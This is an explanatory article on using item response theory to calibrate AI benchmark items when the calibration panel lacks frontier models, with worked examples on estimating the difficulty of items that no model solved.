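# Calibrating hard benchmark items when frontier AI models are stronger than the calibration panel

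## How benchmark items are calibrated on a panel of AI models

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for tests. It uses a record of right and wrong answers to jointly estimate how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. Psychologists and educational testers developed it in the twentieth century for testing people. AI researchers have since applied it to benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks used to compare AI models. Here the AI models are the test-takers, and each question or task is an item.

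The estimates depend on which models were tested, known as the calibration panel. If no model on the panel can solve the hardest items, the panel's answers provide little information about those items, which are the ones on which stronger models will later differ. This problem is common because many panels lack the strongest models available at the time.

### From a table of answers to a curve

Calibration starts from a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item, holding a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one. Stanford University's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement, lists the sizes of many such tables. The table for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, has 134 rows and 500 columns. The table for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, has 19 rows and 1,792 columns. Human testing usually has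 thousands of examinees and far fewer questions, according to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). This difference matters because the precision of the item estimates depends mainly on the number of distinct respondents. Asking the same model the same question again may reduce noise but does not add a respondent, according to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026).

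The simplest summaries of the matrix are its averages. A row average is a model's accuracy, and a column average is the share of the panel that solved an item. Each depends on the company it keeps: accuracy falls when the benchmark's makers add hard items, and an item's solve rate rises when strong models join the panel. IRT tries to separate the two by placing models and items on one scale and linking them with a curve. The usual choice is the two-parameter model (2PL):

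P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance of a correct answer. Ability, θ, is the model's position on the scale. Difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance is one half. Discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises with ability around that point. The table shows the formula applied to an easy item and a hard one.

| Ability θ | Easy item (a = 1, b = −1) | Hard item (a = 2, b = 2) |
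|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 98% | 88% |

The easy item separates models with abilities between −1 and 1 better than the hard item does. Between 1 and 3, the chance of a correct answer barely changes on the easy item but rises by 76 percentage points on the hard one.

a(θ − b) is the logarithm of the odds of success, measured in logits. When a = 1, a model whose ability is one logit above an item's difficulty has 2.72 to 1 odds of success, or a 73% chance, as Briggs calculates in a tutorial on IRT software.

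Setting a to the same value for all items gives the Rasch model, in which the estimate of an AI model's ability depends only on how many items it solved, not on which ones. The 2PL instead weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination. Benchmark data tend to favour the 2PL. On all eight benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, statistical tests rejected equal discriminations, and the fitted values varied by roughly a factor of ten within each benchmark. However, the 2PL requires estimating a second unknown for every item from the same few rows. For multiple-choice items, the three-parameter model (3PL) adds a guessing floor c, P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), with c near 0.25 when there are four options.

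All these formulas assume that a single number, θ, describes a model's ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that a model with a higher θ has a higher predicted chance of success on every item. The formulas therefore do not fit a model that is strong in mathematics but weak in coding when a benchmark mixes the two. They also assume that, for a model of a given ability, success on one item does not change the chance of success on another.

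### Calibration and scoring

Calibration estimates a and b from the panel. In its basic form, a program searches for the item parameters and panel abilities that make the observed matrix most probable. Stanford University's *Learning*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes the steps for the Rasch model. The program starts from a guess, computes the predicted chance of a correct answer for every cell, and subtracts it from the observed 1 or 0. It then raises θ for any model that did better than predicted and raises b for any item on which the panel did worse than predicted. The program repeats this until the differences cancel out. Common variants treat the panel's abilities as draws from a bell curve, or add a prior, which is a distribution assumed for a parameter before any data come in. The prior pulls weakly supported estimates towards its centre.

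After calibration, the evaluator can score a model outside the panel by holding a and b fixed, giving the model some or all of the items and estimating only its θ. For example, in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks using the answers of 102 language models. They then held the item parameters fixed while scoring checkpoints (versions saved during training) of six other models.

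Freezing the item parameters keeps the scale fixed when a new model is added, so two models can receive comparable scores even if they answer different items. But the new model's answers then cannot correct mistakes in the calibration. If an item's difficulty b is wrong, the error carries over into the model's ability estimate θ.

### A scale without a zero or a unit

The formula depends on ability θ and difficulty b only through their difference, so adding 5 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change its predictions. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination doesn't change them either. Takayama and Shimizu write both changes as a single transformation and conclude that the analyst must impose two constraints, one to set the scale's origin and one to set its unit. Briggs compares the scale to temperature in Celsius, where zero does not mean an absence of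 heat and the size of a degree is a convention.

The usual convention sets the panel's mean ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so a difficulty of 2 means only "two standard deviations above the average panel model." Discrimination (*a*) also depends on the panel's spread. Briggs fits the Rasch model twice to the answers of 1,000 people to five items from a law school admission test. The two fits give the same curve in different units, with an ability standard deviation of 0.76 when *a* is fixed at 1, and *a* = 0.76 when the standard deviation is fixed at 1.

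There is no natural population of AI models for the panel to represent, so under this convention the difficulty scale depends on which models researchers chose to evaluate. Truong and Koyejo (2025) call this population arbitrary in *AI Measurement Science*. If a second team calibrates the same items on a panel with the same spread of ability but an average one unit higher, a difficulty of 2 becomes a difficulty of 1. This shift alone does no harm, because researchers can convert between the scales if the calibrations share enough items or models, but the conversion cannot add information that neither panel provided.

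### Which answers are informative

Fisher information measures how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity, on average. Its inverse approximates the variance of the estimate, so quadrupling the information halves the standard error. An answer that was nearly certain in advance adds almost no information. In the table above, a model at ability 3 solves the easy item 98% of the time, so one more success on that item adds little to the estimate of its ability.

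In the 2PL, an item is most informative about a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty, and this maximum grows with the square of the item's discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated training run on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. As the model's ability rises from −7 to 7, the most informative items shift from very easy to very hard.

The same reasoning applies to estimating an item's difficulty. Models with abilities near that difficulty provide the most information about it. A model at ability −1 will almost surely fail the hard item whether its difficulty is 2 or 4, so that failure does little to distinguish the two values.

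### What calibrated items are for

One use is to shorten tests. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used 100 selected items to estimate models' accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge test of about 14,000 questions, with an average error under 2%. Adaptive tests choose each item based on the answers so far. The method of Hofmann and colleagues always picks the remaining item that gives the most information at the current estimate of ability. On MMLU, it used fifty times fewer items than random selection and gave steadier, more valid results.

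Calibration is also used to rank models, particularly when they have not all answered the same questions, and to audit benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had wrong answer labels. *Models*, the Stanford University textbook's chapter on these formulas, describes a related check that flags an item if models that answer it correctly do no better on the rest of the test than models that get it wrong. On nine benchmarks, this kind of screening reached a precision of up to 84%, with experts confirming as many as 42 of the 50 most suspicious items as invalid.

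All of this depends on the quality of the item estimates. Poor estimates are especially harmful in adaptive testing because it directs a strong model to the hardest items, for which a weak panel provides the least evidence.

### Range restriction

Range restriction means that a panel covers only part of the ability range over which the items will be used. Some items may then be too hard for the panel to give good estimates of their difficulty and discrimination. Separately, models stronger than the panel may solve nearly every well-calibrated item, so those items no longer show how strong the models are.

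Either problem can occur without the other. If a benchmark has nearly impossible items but is used only to compare models like those in the panel, the estimates for those items are poor, but this hardly matters because all the models fail them. A benchmark of easy items may be calibrated very well and still be useless for measuring a strong new model that gets every item right. Both problems occur when a hard benchmark is calibrated on a weak panel, as in this invented example.

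| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel model D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel model E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Newcomer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In this example, every item has a discrimination of 1, and calibration has placed items 1, 2 and 3 at difficulties −1.6, −0.5 and 1.6. Item 4 is an all-fail item, meaning that no panel model solved it. The probability of all five models failing would be about 75% if its difficulty were 3 and about 96% if it were 5. Five failures are unsurprising either way, so the panel's data barely distinguish the two values.

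The difficulty assigned to item 4 barely affects the panel's ability estimates. Models C, D and E, with two correct answers each, receive an ability of about 0.6 if the difficulty is 3 and about 0.7 if it is 5. The newcomer's estimated ability rises from about 2.5 to about 3.4 over the same change. The newcomer was almost certain to get items 1 and 2 right, so its estimate depends mostly on items 3 and 4. Only one panel model solved item 3, and none solved item 4. Checking the calibration only against the panel's own scores would reveal almost nothing wrong.

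If the newcomer had solved all four items, the calculation would have had no finite answer, because a higher θ always makes a perfect record more probable. The all-fail item has no finite difficulty estimate either, because a higher b always makes five failures more probable. A prior makes both estimates finite, but their values then depend heavily on the prior.

Truong and Koyejo explain that if Rasch's formula holds, any sample of respondents yields the same difficulty for an item, so developers could calibrate new questions on whatever models they have and use them on future ones. However, estimates from different samples agree only within sampling error, and the data for item 4 put no upper limit on that error.

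## Which models are left out of calibration panels, and why

Most frontier models are closed, meaning their developers run them on private servers and sell access online. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are easier to test in bulk and make up most of many panels.

Hofmann and colleagues took their 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) used 1,000 entries from the same leaderboard to audit MMLU. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calibrated 11 benchmarks on 12 hand-picked models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers.

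| Panel | Date | Models | Closed models | Strong members | Reason for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | September 2025 | 102 | None | Strongest not named | The study concerns pretraining; closed models not discussed |
| Paquin and Jain | September 2026 | 1,000 entries, 869 distinct | None | Qwen2-72B; strongest not named | None given; extension to closed models left open |
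| Zhou and colleagues | May 2025 | 12 | Several, but no GPT or Claude | DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 | None given for GPT and Claude |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | August 2026 | 192 | GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, often smaller or older versions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3 | None given |

The largest panel, Paquin and Jain's, has 1,000 entries, but these include duplicates and many variants of the same base models, and cover only 50 combinations of model family and size. The strongest entry has an estimated ability of 3.14, while the hardest item has an estimated difficulty of 7.12. When Paquin and Jain split the panel into two random halves and calibrated each separately, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. This is good evidence that the choice of leaderboard entries adds little noise, but not evidence about range restriction, because both halves lack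 the same stronger models.

Hofmann and colleagues wanted to track open models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so frontier models mattered little for their purpose. They kept only pretrained models and dropped fine-tuned, merged and distilled ones because clusters of near-identical models could skew the fit. The absence of frontier models starts to matter when someone reuses the published item estimates to score a much stronger model.

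Zhou and colleagues chose eight strong models, then added four weak ones, such as Vicuna-7B, because they worried that strong models alone would solve most items and hide the differences between them. But twelve models are very few for a formula with four unknowns per item.

The safety panel includes closed models from the main American developers, but not always their best. It has GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano, but not the full-size GPT-5 or GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lack answers on at least one benchmark, so the analyses that span all eight benchmarks exclude them. These omissions may matter less here than on a mathematics test, because "ability" on several of these benchmarks means readiness to refuse harmful requests, and a more capable model does not necessarily refuse more.

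### The cost of one more row

To add a model to a panel, an evaluator has to buy its answers to the items. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. The benchmark in *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) has 820 reasoning problems and a panel that does include frontier models. Each model attempts every problem five times, which takes about 56 million tokens, or roughly 13,700 per answer.

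Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives list prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1.

| Cost of one model's answers | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five attempts, if all tokens were input | $5.60 | $840 |
| Five attempts, if all tokens were output | $22.40 | $4,200 |
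| One attempt, if all tokens were output | $4.48 | $840 |

The actual cost of five attempts lies between the first two rows, probably nearer the second, because the models write long chains of reasoning for fairly short problems. Both models are now old, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is itself closed, so the table illustrates the gap between a cheap model and an expensive one rather than current costs. The table also uses the same number of tokens for both models, but a frontier model at high reasoning effort writes more than a cheap model that answers at once, which would widen the gap.

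At the output prices, a hundred cheap rows cost about $2,200, while five expensive ones cost $21,000. Grading adds little to the cost of the expensive rows. Patel and colleagues estimate that a single AI judge uses about 20 million tokens per model, which would cost at most $8 at Gemini 2.0 Flash's prices.

Giving frontier models only the hardest items saves less money than giving them a random sample of the same size, because the hardest items are also the most expensive to run. Patel and colleagues found that the number of tokens per problem rises roughly exponentially with the problem's estimated difficulty. Running a frontier model on the hardest tenth of a benchmark would therefore cost more than a tenth of what the whole benchmark costs.

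### Agent tasks

Costs climb further when the items are agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that runs agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. That averages less than $2 per attempt, but Hugging Face reports a very wide spread:

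| Benchmark | Items | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | $4 to $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | $5 to $1,610 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | not stated | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench (replicating research papers) | 20 | about $9,500 |

Getting one model's response to one item can cost $32 on the software benchmark and $475 on PaperBench, compared with about $1 for an expensive model's answer in the GIM calculation. Running every combination on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

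A more expensive agent is not reliably a stronger respondent. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. On Online Mind2Web, one scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and solved 40% of tasks, while another with GPT-5 at medium effort cost $171 and solved 42%. To find the strongest respondents, an evaluator may have to pay to run each model with several scaffolds.

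Shorter tests offer limited help. For ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, researchers have cut computing costs 100-fold to 200-fold while nearly preserving the ranking of models. For agent benchmarks, Hugging Face reports savings of only 2-fold to 3.5-fold, from a filter that keeps tasks with past success rates between 30% and 70%. This filter suits ranking, but it discards the tasks that almost no agent has solved, whose difficulty is least certain.

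### Answers that outsiders cannot get

Calibration panels could include frontier models without paying to run them if developers shared the models' answers to each item. Developers routinely run their new models on public benchmarks but usually report only one accuracy figure per benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) points out that every benchmark run produces a record of each item, answer and score, and that evaluators routinely discard this record after computing the average. Without it, outsiders cannot fill in the model's row of the response matrix.

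Private test sets are another barrier to including closed models. Benchmark owners keep questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, but testing a closed model requires sending the questions to the servers where it runs. Patel and colleagues keep 205 of their 820 problems private and rely on agreements that bar providers from training on the data. An owner who has no such agreement, or does not trust it, can still run open-weight models on its own computers. Concern about leaks therefore leads to panels with a larger share of open models.

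Some models are left out because their developers have retired them, offer them only to selected customers or keep them for internal use. A retired model's earlier answers remain usable, but nobody can collect its answers to items written since, including the harder questions that a benchmark's makers add to keep up with progress. Developers can avoid some of these limits. Patel and colleagues, who work at Meta, calibrated their benchmark on 53 test configurations. They withheld the results of six for confidentiality but included those configurations' answers when calculating the item estimates that everyone else uses.

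Even an accessible model may not stay the same. Without notice, a provider can change the version behind a name, compress it to save memory or route requests to different hardware. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports collecting answers from 16 services a second time. One service's scored answers on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, differed from those of two months earlier on 33.6% of items. Scores on this test are often unstable, and a typical service's differed between runs on 25% of items. For this service, however, repeated sampling predicted a difference on only 2%, so the model behind the name had very probably changed.

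If a model changes but keeps its name, answers collected at different times may come from what are in effect two respondents with different abilities. If an evaluator merges those answers into one row, the estimates for the items in each batch will partly reflect the difference in ability. Open-weight models avoid this problem if the evaluator keeps the original file and the settings used to run it.

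### Calls for item-level releases

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish four things by default: the content of each item, the test conditions, the model's responses and the scores. To show that this is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, a repository with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The average is about 67 responses per item, but the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252, so a benchmark can have a very small calibration panel even in a large repository.

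Evaluators store results in incompatible formats, a related problem that Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) address in *Every Eval Ever*. They define a common format, supply programs that convert existing logs into it, and host a public repository that anyone can contribute to. By May 2026 the repository held more than 200,000 aggregate results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. They conservatively estimate that rerunning these evaluations would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

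Most of the repository's results cannot be used directly for calibration because they lack answers to individual items. The file containing those answers is optional, and Batzner and colleagues describe such data as rare in current reporting. Commercial models are well represented in the aggregate results, where five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems and OpenAI's GPT models dominate, but their item-level answers are scarce. Where the repository has these answers, they can serve directly as panel data. Batzner and colleagues demonstrate this by fitting an IRT model to three datasets, including the science test GPQA Diamond.

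Pooling answers from different sources brings its own errors. Evaluators have reported MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B because they used different testing software. In the repository, 98% of result rows omit the platform the model ran on or mark it as unknown. An analyst who combines such rows may mistake a difference in testing conditions for a difference in ability.

Owners of private tests are also limited in what they can release, because publishing the questions would destroy their value. Calibration needs only the response matrix, though, so an owner could release that and keep the questions secret. The frontier models' answers would still be difficult to obtain.

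### Falling prices and the moving frontier

The cost barrier shrinks quickly for any fixed level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch AI, a research group, compared models on six benchmarks over three years and found that the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year.

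The larger figures should be read with caution because the fastest declines came in the last year of Epoch AI's data, and Epoch AI was unsure they would continue. It also measured the price per token, which leaves out any extra tokens a newer model writes to reach the same score. *The Price of Progress* cites another estimate of a 24.5-fold yearly decline for MATH 500, a mathematics test, but only a 3.23-fold decline for AIME 2024, a set of harder competition problems.

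If the price of a given level of performance falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year, a run that costs $4,200 today could be matched for $420 to $840 in a year and $42 to $168 in two. But the best performance available will have improved by then, and *The Price of Progress* found that reaching the top scores has required more expensive models. A panel bought on a fixed budget therefore lags behind the frontier. If the budget covers a tenth of the price of a frontier run, the lag is one year when prices fall 10-fold a year, about 1.4 years when they fall 5-fold, and about two years at the rate for AIME 2024.

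Waiting improves the calibration of old items. Once models as strong as last year's frontier are cheap to run, an evaluator can add many of them to the panel, and some will solve items that the earlier panel always failed. But the new estimates come too late to be used in the first scores of the models that made those items worth calibrating.

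## Estimating difficulty when few or no models solve an item

Until stronger models join the panel, an evaluator has to estimate the difficulty of the hardest items mostly from failures. A failure suggests that an item's difficulty exceeds the model's ability, but gives little information about by how much. To isolate this problem, suppose the abilities of the panel models are known and every item has the same known discrimination, a = 1 unless stated otherwise. In practice, the evaluator also has to estimate these values from the panel's responses, which adds error.

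### How much one answer reveals about difficulty

Let y be 1 if a model solves the item and 0 if it fails. The 2PL gives this answer the log-probability

y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)

As b increases, this quantity changes at the rate −a(y − P). A success therefore favours a lower b and a failure favours a higher one, and the push is strongest when the answer is surprising. Fisher information is the average square of this rate. Because (y − P)² averages P(1 − P), one model's answer provides this much information about difficulty:

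I(b) = a²P(1 − P)

| Ability of the model | Chance of success | Information about b | Models needed to match one at the item's difficulty | Standard error of b from 100 such models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to b | 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 logits below | 12% | 0.105 | 2.4 | 0.31 |
| 3 logits below | 4.7% | 0.045 | 5.5 | 0.47 |
| 4 logits below | 1.8% | 0.018 | 14 | 0.75 |

When P is small, P(1 − P) is almost equal to P, so the total information from a weak panel is roughly its expected number of successes. A hundred models 4 logits below an item will produce about two successes, and most of the panel's information about the item's difficulty comes from those two answers.

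As a model's ability falls further below an item's difficulty, its response gives less information about that difficulty, and the drop is steeper for items with high discrimination. Doubling the discrimination a from 1 to 2 raises the information from a model at the item's difficulty from 0.25 to 1, but cuts the information from a model three units below it from 0.045 to about 0.01. The difficulty of the items that would best separate strong models is therefore especially hard to estimate from weak models.

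### When a few models succeed

The standard errors in the table come from an approximation that is inaccurate when successes are rare. The next table instead gives exact binomial intervals for 100 models that all have an ability of 0.

| Models that solve the item | Estimated difficulty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 to 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.1 to 4.1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.9 to 8.3 |

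The intervals extend much further up than down. With one success, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.0 and an interval of 2.6 to 6.6, so software that prints only a standard error leaves out most of the upper tail.

One extra success also moves the estimate a long way, from 4.6 to 3.9, and ordinary noise can produce that change. When *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* repeated its questions on Do-Not-Answer, a safety benchmark with a stable automatic judge, the typical service's scored results differed between runs on 2.8% of items. If only 1% of the failures on a hard item turned into successes on a second run, a panel of 100 would gain one success.

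### When no model succeeds

For an all-fail item, the probability of the observed answers is the product of the models' chances of failing. With 100 models at ability 0, it is

L(b) = [1 / (1 + exp(−b))]¹⁰⁰

This rises towards 1 as b grows and never reaches a peak. The probability of one hundred failures is 0.8% at a difficulty of 3, 16% at 4, 51% at 5 and 97% at 8. The failures therefore rule out low difficulties but not high ones.

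Without further assumptions, such data give only a lower bound on the item's difficulty. The usual 95% bound is the difficulty at which the probability of 100 failures is 5%. At that difficulty, each model fails with probability 0.05^(1/100) = 0.9705 and succeeds with probability 0.0295, so b = log(0.9705/0.0295), or about 3.5.

For larger panels, the bound is close to log(N/3), where N is the number of models. The bound is 1.3 logits for 12 models, 3.5 for 100 and 5.8 for 1,000. Making the panel ten times larger raises the bound by 2.3 logits, as does raising every model's ability by 2.3 logits. If the abilities of 100 models follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, instead of all being 0, the bound rises to about 4.0. The strongest tenth of the models account for nearly two fifths of the evidence in that case.

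The bound on difficulty (b) also depends on discrimination (a), because the failures constrain only the product of a and b. The same 100 failures imply a difficulty of at least 7.0 if a is 0.5, and at least 1.7 if a is 2.

Repeated attempts also raise the bound, but in a more limited sense. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) calibrated 25 benchmarks, giving each of 12 models up to 32 attempts per item on the benchmarks that do not involve agents. If all 12 models had an ability of 0 and failed every attempt, the 384 failures would imply a difficulty of at least 4.8, compared with 1.3 if each model had failed once. But the higher bound treats the attempts as if they came from 384 different models. If the 12 models share a gap in their knowledge, further attempts will keep failing for the same reason.

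### How the fitting method supplies a number

Most calibration programs report a single difficulty for every item they keep. When every model fails an item, that number necessarily depends partly on the estimation method.

Plain maximum likelihood gives no finite difficulty estimate for an item that every model fails. The program described earlier raises the difficulty, b, whenever the panel does worse than predicted. This is always the case for such an item, so the result depends on when the program stops. With 100 models at ability 0 and a step size of 0.05, a simple version of the program reaches a difficulty of 9.2 after 2,000 steps and 11.5 after 20,000. Marginal maximum likelihood, which averages over a bell curve of abilities instead of estimating each model's ability separately, also gives no finite estimate of b.

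A prior solves this by making extreme difficulties less probable in advance. With a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation s, the most probable difficulty is the one that maximises

N log[1 / (1 + exp(−b))] − b² / (2s²)

As b increases, the first term rises ever more slowly while the second falls ever faster. Their sum is highest where N / (1 + exp(b)) = b / s². Penalised maximum likelihood is the same calculation, with the second term as the penalty.

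| Failing models | Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable difficulty | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.5 to 4.5 |
| 100 | 3 | 5.2 | 3.6 to 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5.2 | 4.6 to 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 7.1 | 5.7 to 10.4 |

Widening the prior from 1 to 3 has about the same effect on the most probable value as adding 900 models. The two priors give values 1.8 logits apart with 100 models and 1.9 apart with 1,000, so adding models does not make the choice of prior less important, although a larger sample usually does.

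Paquin and Jain use a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 and say that, with 1,000 models per item, the data outweigh the prior. That is reasonable for the many MMLU questions that some models solve and others fail, but the table shows that the data would not outweigh the prior for an item that every model fails.

The narrow prior also produces a narrow interval, which can be misleading. With 100 failures, it makes any difficulty above 4.5 look improbable, even though a difficulty of 8 fits the failures better than a difficulty of 4. A standard deviation of 1 would suit a benchmark whose items are spread about as widely as the panel's abilities, but it is hard to defend for one written to be too hard for the panel.

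#### Older rules for extreme scores

Educational testers met this problem long before AI researchers did, because some examinees get every question wrong. *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* lists several ways to produce a finite estimate, including adding an artificial success and an artificial failure to every record, or choosing the value at which an all-fail record has a probability of one half.

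Winsteps, a widely used program for the Rasch model, instead treats an all-fail score as slightly above zero. According to Winsteps' *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures = 0.3*, a page of its manual, the default adjustment is 0.3 points. An older program, Bigsteps, used 0.5, and the manual says that work by the statistician John Tukey supports 0.167. Applied to 100 failures by models at ability 0, these rules give quite different difficulties:

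| Rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 | 3.4 |
| One artificial success and one artificial failure | 4.6 |
| Even chance of an all-fail record | 5.0 |
| Normal prior with a standard deviation of 3 | 5.2 |
| Score of 0.5 instead of 0 | 5.3 |
| Score of 0.3 instead of 0 | 5.8 |
| Score of 0.167 instead of 0 | 6.4 |

A new model with an ability of 5 would have an 83% chance of solving the item according to the first row and a 20% chance according to the last. The panel's answers are equally consistent with both predictions.

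#### Bayesian and variational fits

A Bayesian fit can give the whole posterior, the distribution of plausible difficulties after combining the prior with the models' answers. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) does this by drawing many samples from the posterior. It can describe the posterior's long upper tail correctly, but when every model fails an item, the prior determines the shape of that tail.

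Sun and colleagues use MCMC and report that all 25 benchmarks passed their diagnostic checks. Three of the seven checks test whether the sampler explored the posterior properly, which can happen even when the posterior merely reflects the prior. They also rescale difficulties to run from 0 to 1 within each benchmark and look for gaps between neighbouring items. Any items that every model failed would sit at the top of that scale, so the prior would influence both the range being rescaled and the gaps near the hard end.

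MCMC is slow on large benchmarks. A variational fit is faster because it approximates the posterior with a simpler shape, often a bell curve for each unknown, adjusted to match as closely as possible. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) found it orders of magnitude faster than MCMC and equally accurate. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) compared variational fitting with marginal maximum likelihood on human answers, then applied variational fitting to neural networks' answers.

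A variational fit can agree with MCMC over a whole test and still differ on all-fail items, because it approximates their skewed posteriors with a symmetric bell curve. With 100 failures and a prior standard deviation of 3, the exact 95% interval runs from 3.6 to 9.0 logits. The best-fitting bell curve gives 3.5 to 8.0, so its upper end is one logit too low. This error is smaller than the difference between the two priors in the table, so the choice of prior deserves more attention than the choice between MCMC and a variational fit.

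#### Learning the spread of difficulties from the other items

An analyst can estimate the prior's width from the benchmark instead of fixing it in advance. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, does this for SWE-bench Verified, using 166 public runs of coding agents. Each run solved between 0.4% and 79.2% of the 500 tasks. Bulut treats task difficulties as draws from a bell curve and estimates its width together with the model's other parameters. This gives every task a finite difficulty, including the 27 that no run solved.

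This is better than an arbitrary width, because it is based on how much the other tasks vary in difficulty. But it assumes that the difficulties of the unsolved tasks follow the same bell curve as those of the solved ones. Also, a Rasch-type model such as Bulut's gives the same difficulty to tasks with the same number of solvers, apart from any adjustment for known features such as the code repository they come from. If one of the 27 were just beyond the best agent and another were impossible, both would get about the same estimate.

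### Deleting all-fail items

Many analysts avoid the problem by removing these items before fitting, which is the traditional approach. According to *Extreme scores*, another page of the Winsteps manual, the program drops them during estimation because they correspond to infinite values. Removing them can leave some test-takers with no correct or no wrong answers, so the program may have to drop those test-takers too and repeat the process.

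In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) ran 29 models on 513 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam and excluded from the analysis the 85 that every model failed. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* removed 188 of its 5,255 items because they had no answers or all models received the same score. Bulut also fitted a 2PL model to SWE-bench Verified, using only the 473 tasks that at least one run had solved.

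Deleting these items has little effect on comparisons among the panel's own members, but it makes the benchmark look easier than it is. Sharma and colleagues report a median difficulty of 0.41 for the 428 questions they kept and call the benchmark moderately challenging for these models. If the 85 deleted questions were restored at the hard end, the median question would be the one now at about the 60th percentile of difficulty among the 428.

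Deletion also biases the estimates for the hard items that remain. Suppose an item has a true difficulty of 6 and the panel again consists of 100 models at ability 0. There is a 78% chance that no model solves the item, in which case the analyst deletes it. If any model does solve it, the estimate can be no higher than 4.6, the value for a single success, so it is at least 1.4 logits too low.

Whether an item counts as all-fail can depend on which models are in the panel. Sharma and colleagues had excluded seven models that were each missing more than 5% of their answers. When they restored these models as a check, the number of usable questions rose from 428 to 444. For each of the 16 added questions, at least one of the seven had apparently answered correctly, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

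Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items. They exclude items that every model failed from training and predict that a new model will fail them too. This works in their tests, which split the 65 models at random into 55 for calibration and 10 for evaluation, because the two groups cover much the same range of ability. For a model stronger than all 65, it means assuming that the model can't solve any item the others all failed.

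### Correct guesses

So far, we have assumed that a model that answers an item correctly can solve it, but on multiple-choice questions it may have guessed. Suppose a question with four options is far beyond every model in a panel of 100, and each model picks an option at random. About 25 will answer correctly. A 2PL, which has no guessing floor, then puts the difficulty at log(75/25), or about 1.1, which makes the question look only moderately hard.

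The error depends on the number of options. The questions that Sharma and colleagues analysed have between 2 and 21 options, and their 2PL has no guessing floor. If models guessed at random on questions they couldn't solve, the estimated difficulty would be about 0 with two options, 2.2 with ten and 3.0 with 21. Some of the variation in their difficulty estimates may therefore come from the number of options.

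Adding a guessing floor c, as in the 3PL, removes this bias but leaves less information about difficulty, because a success on a hard question could be a guess.

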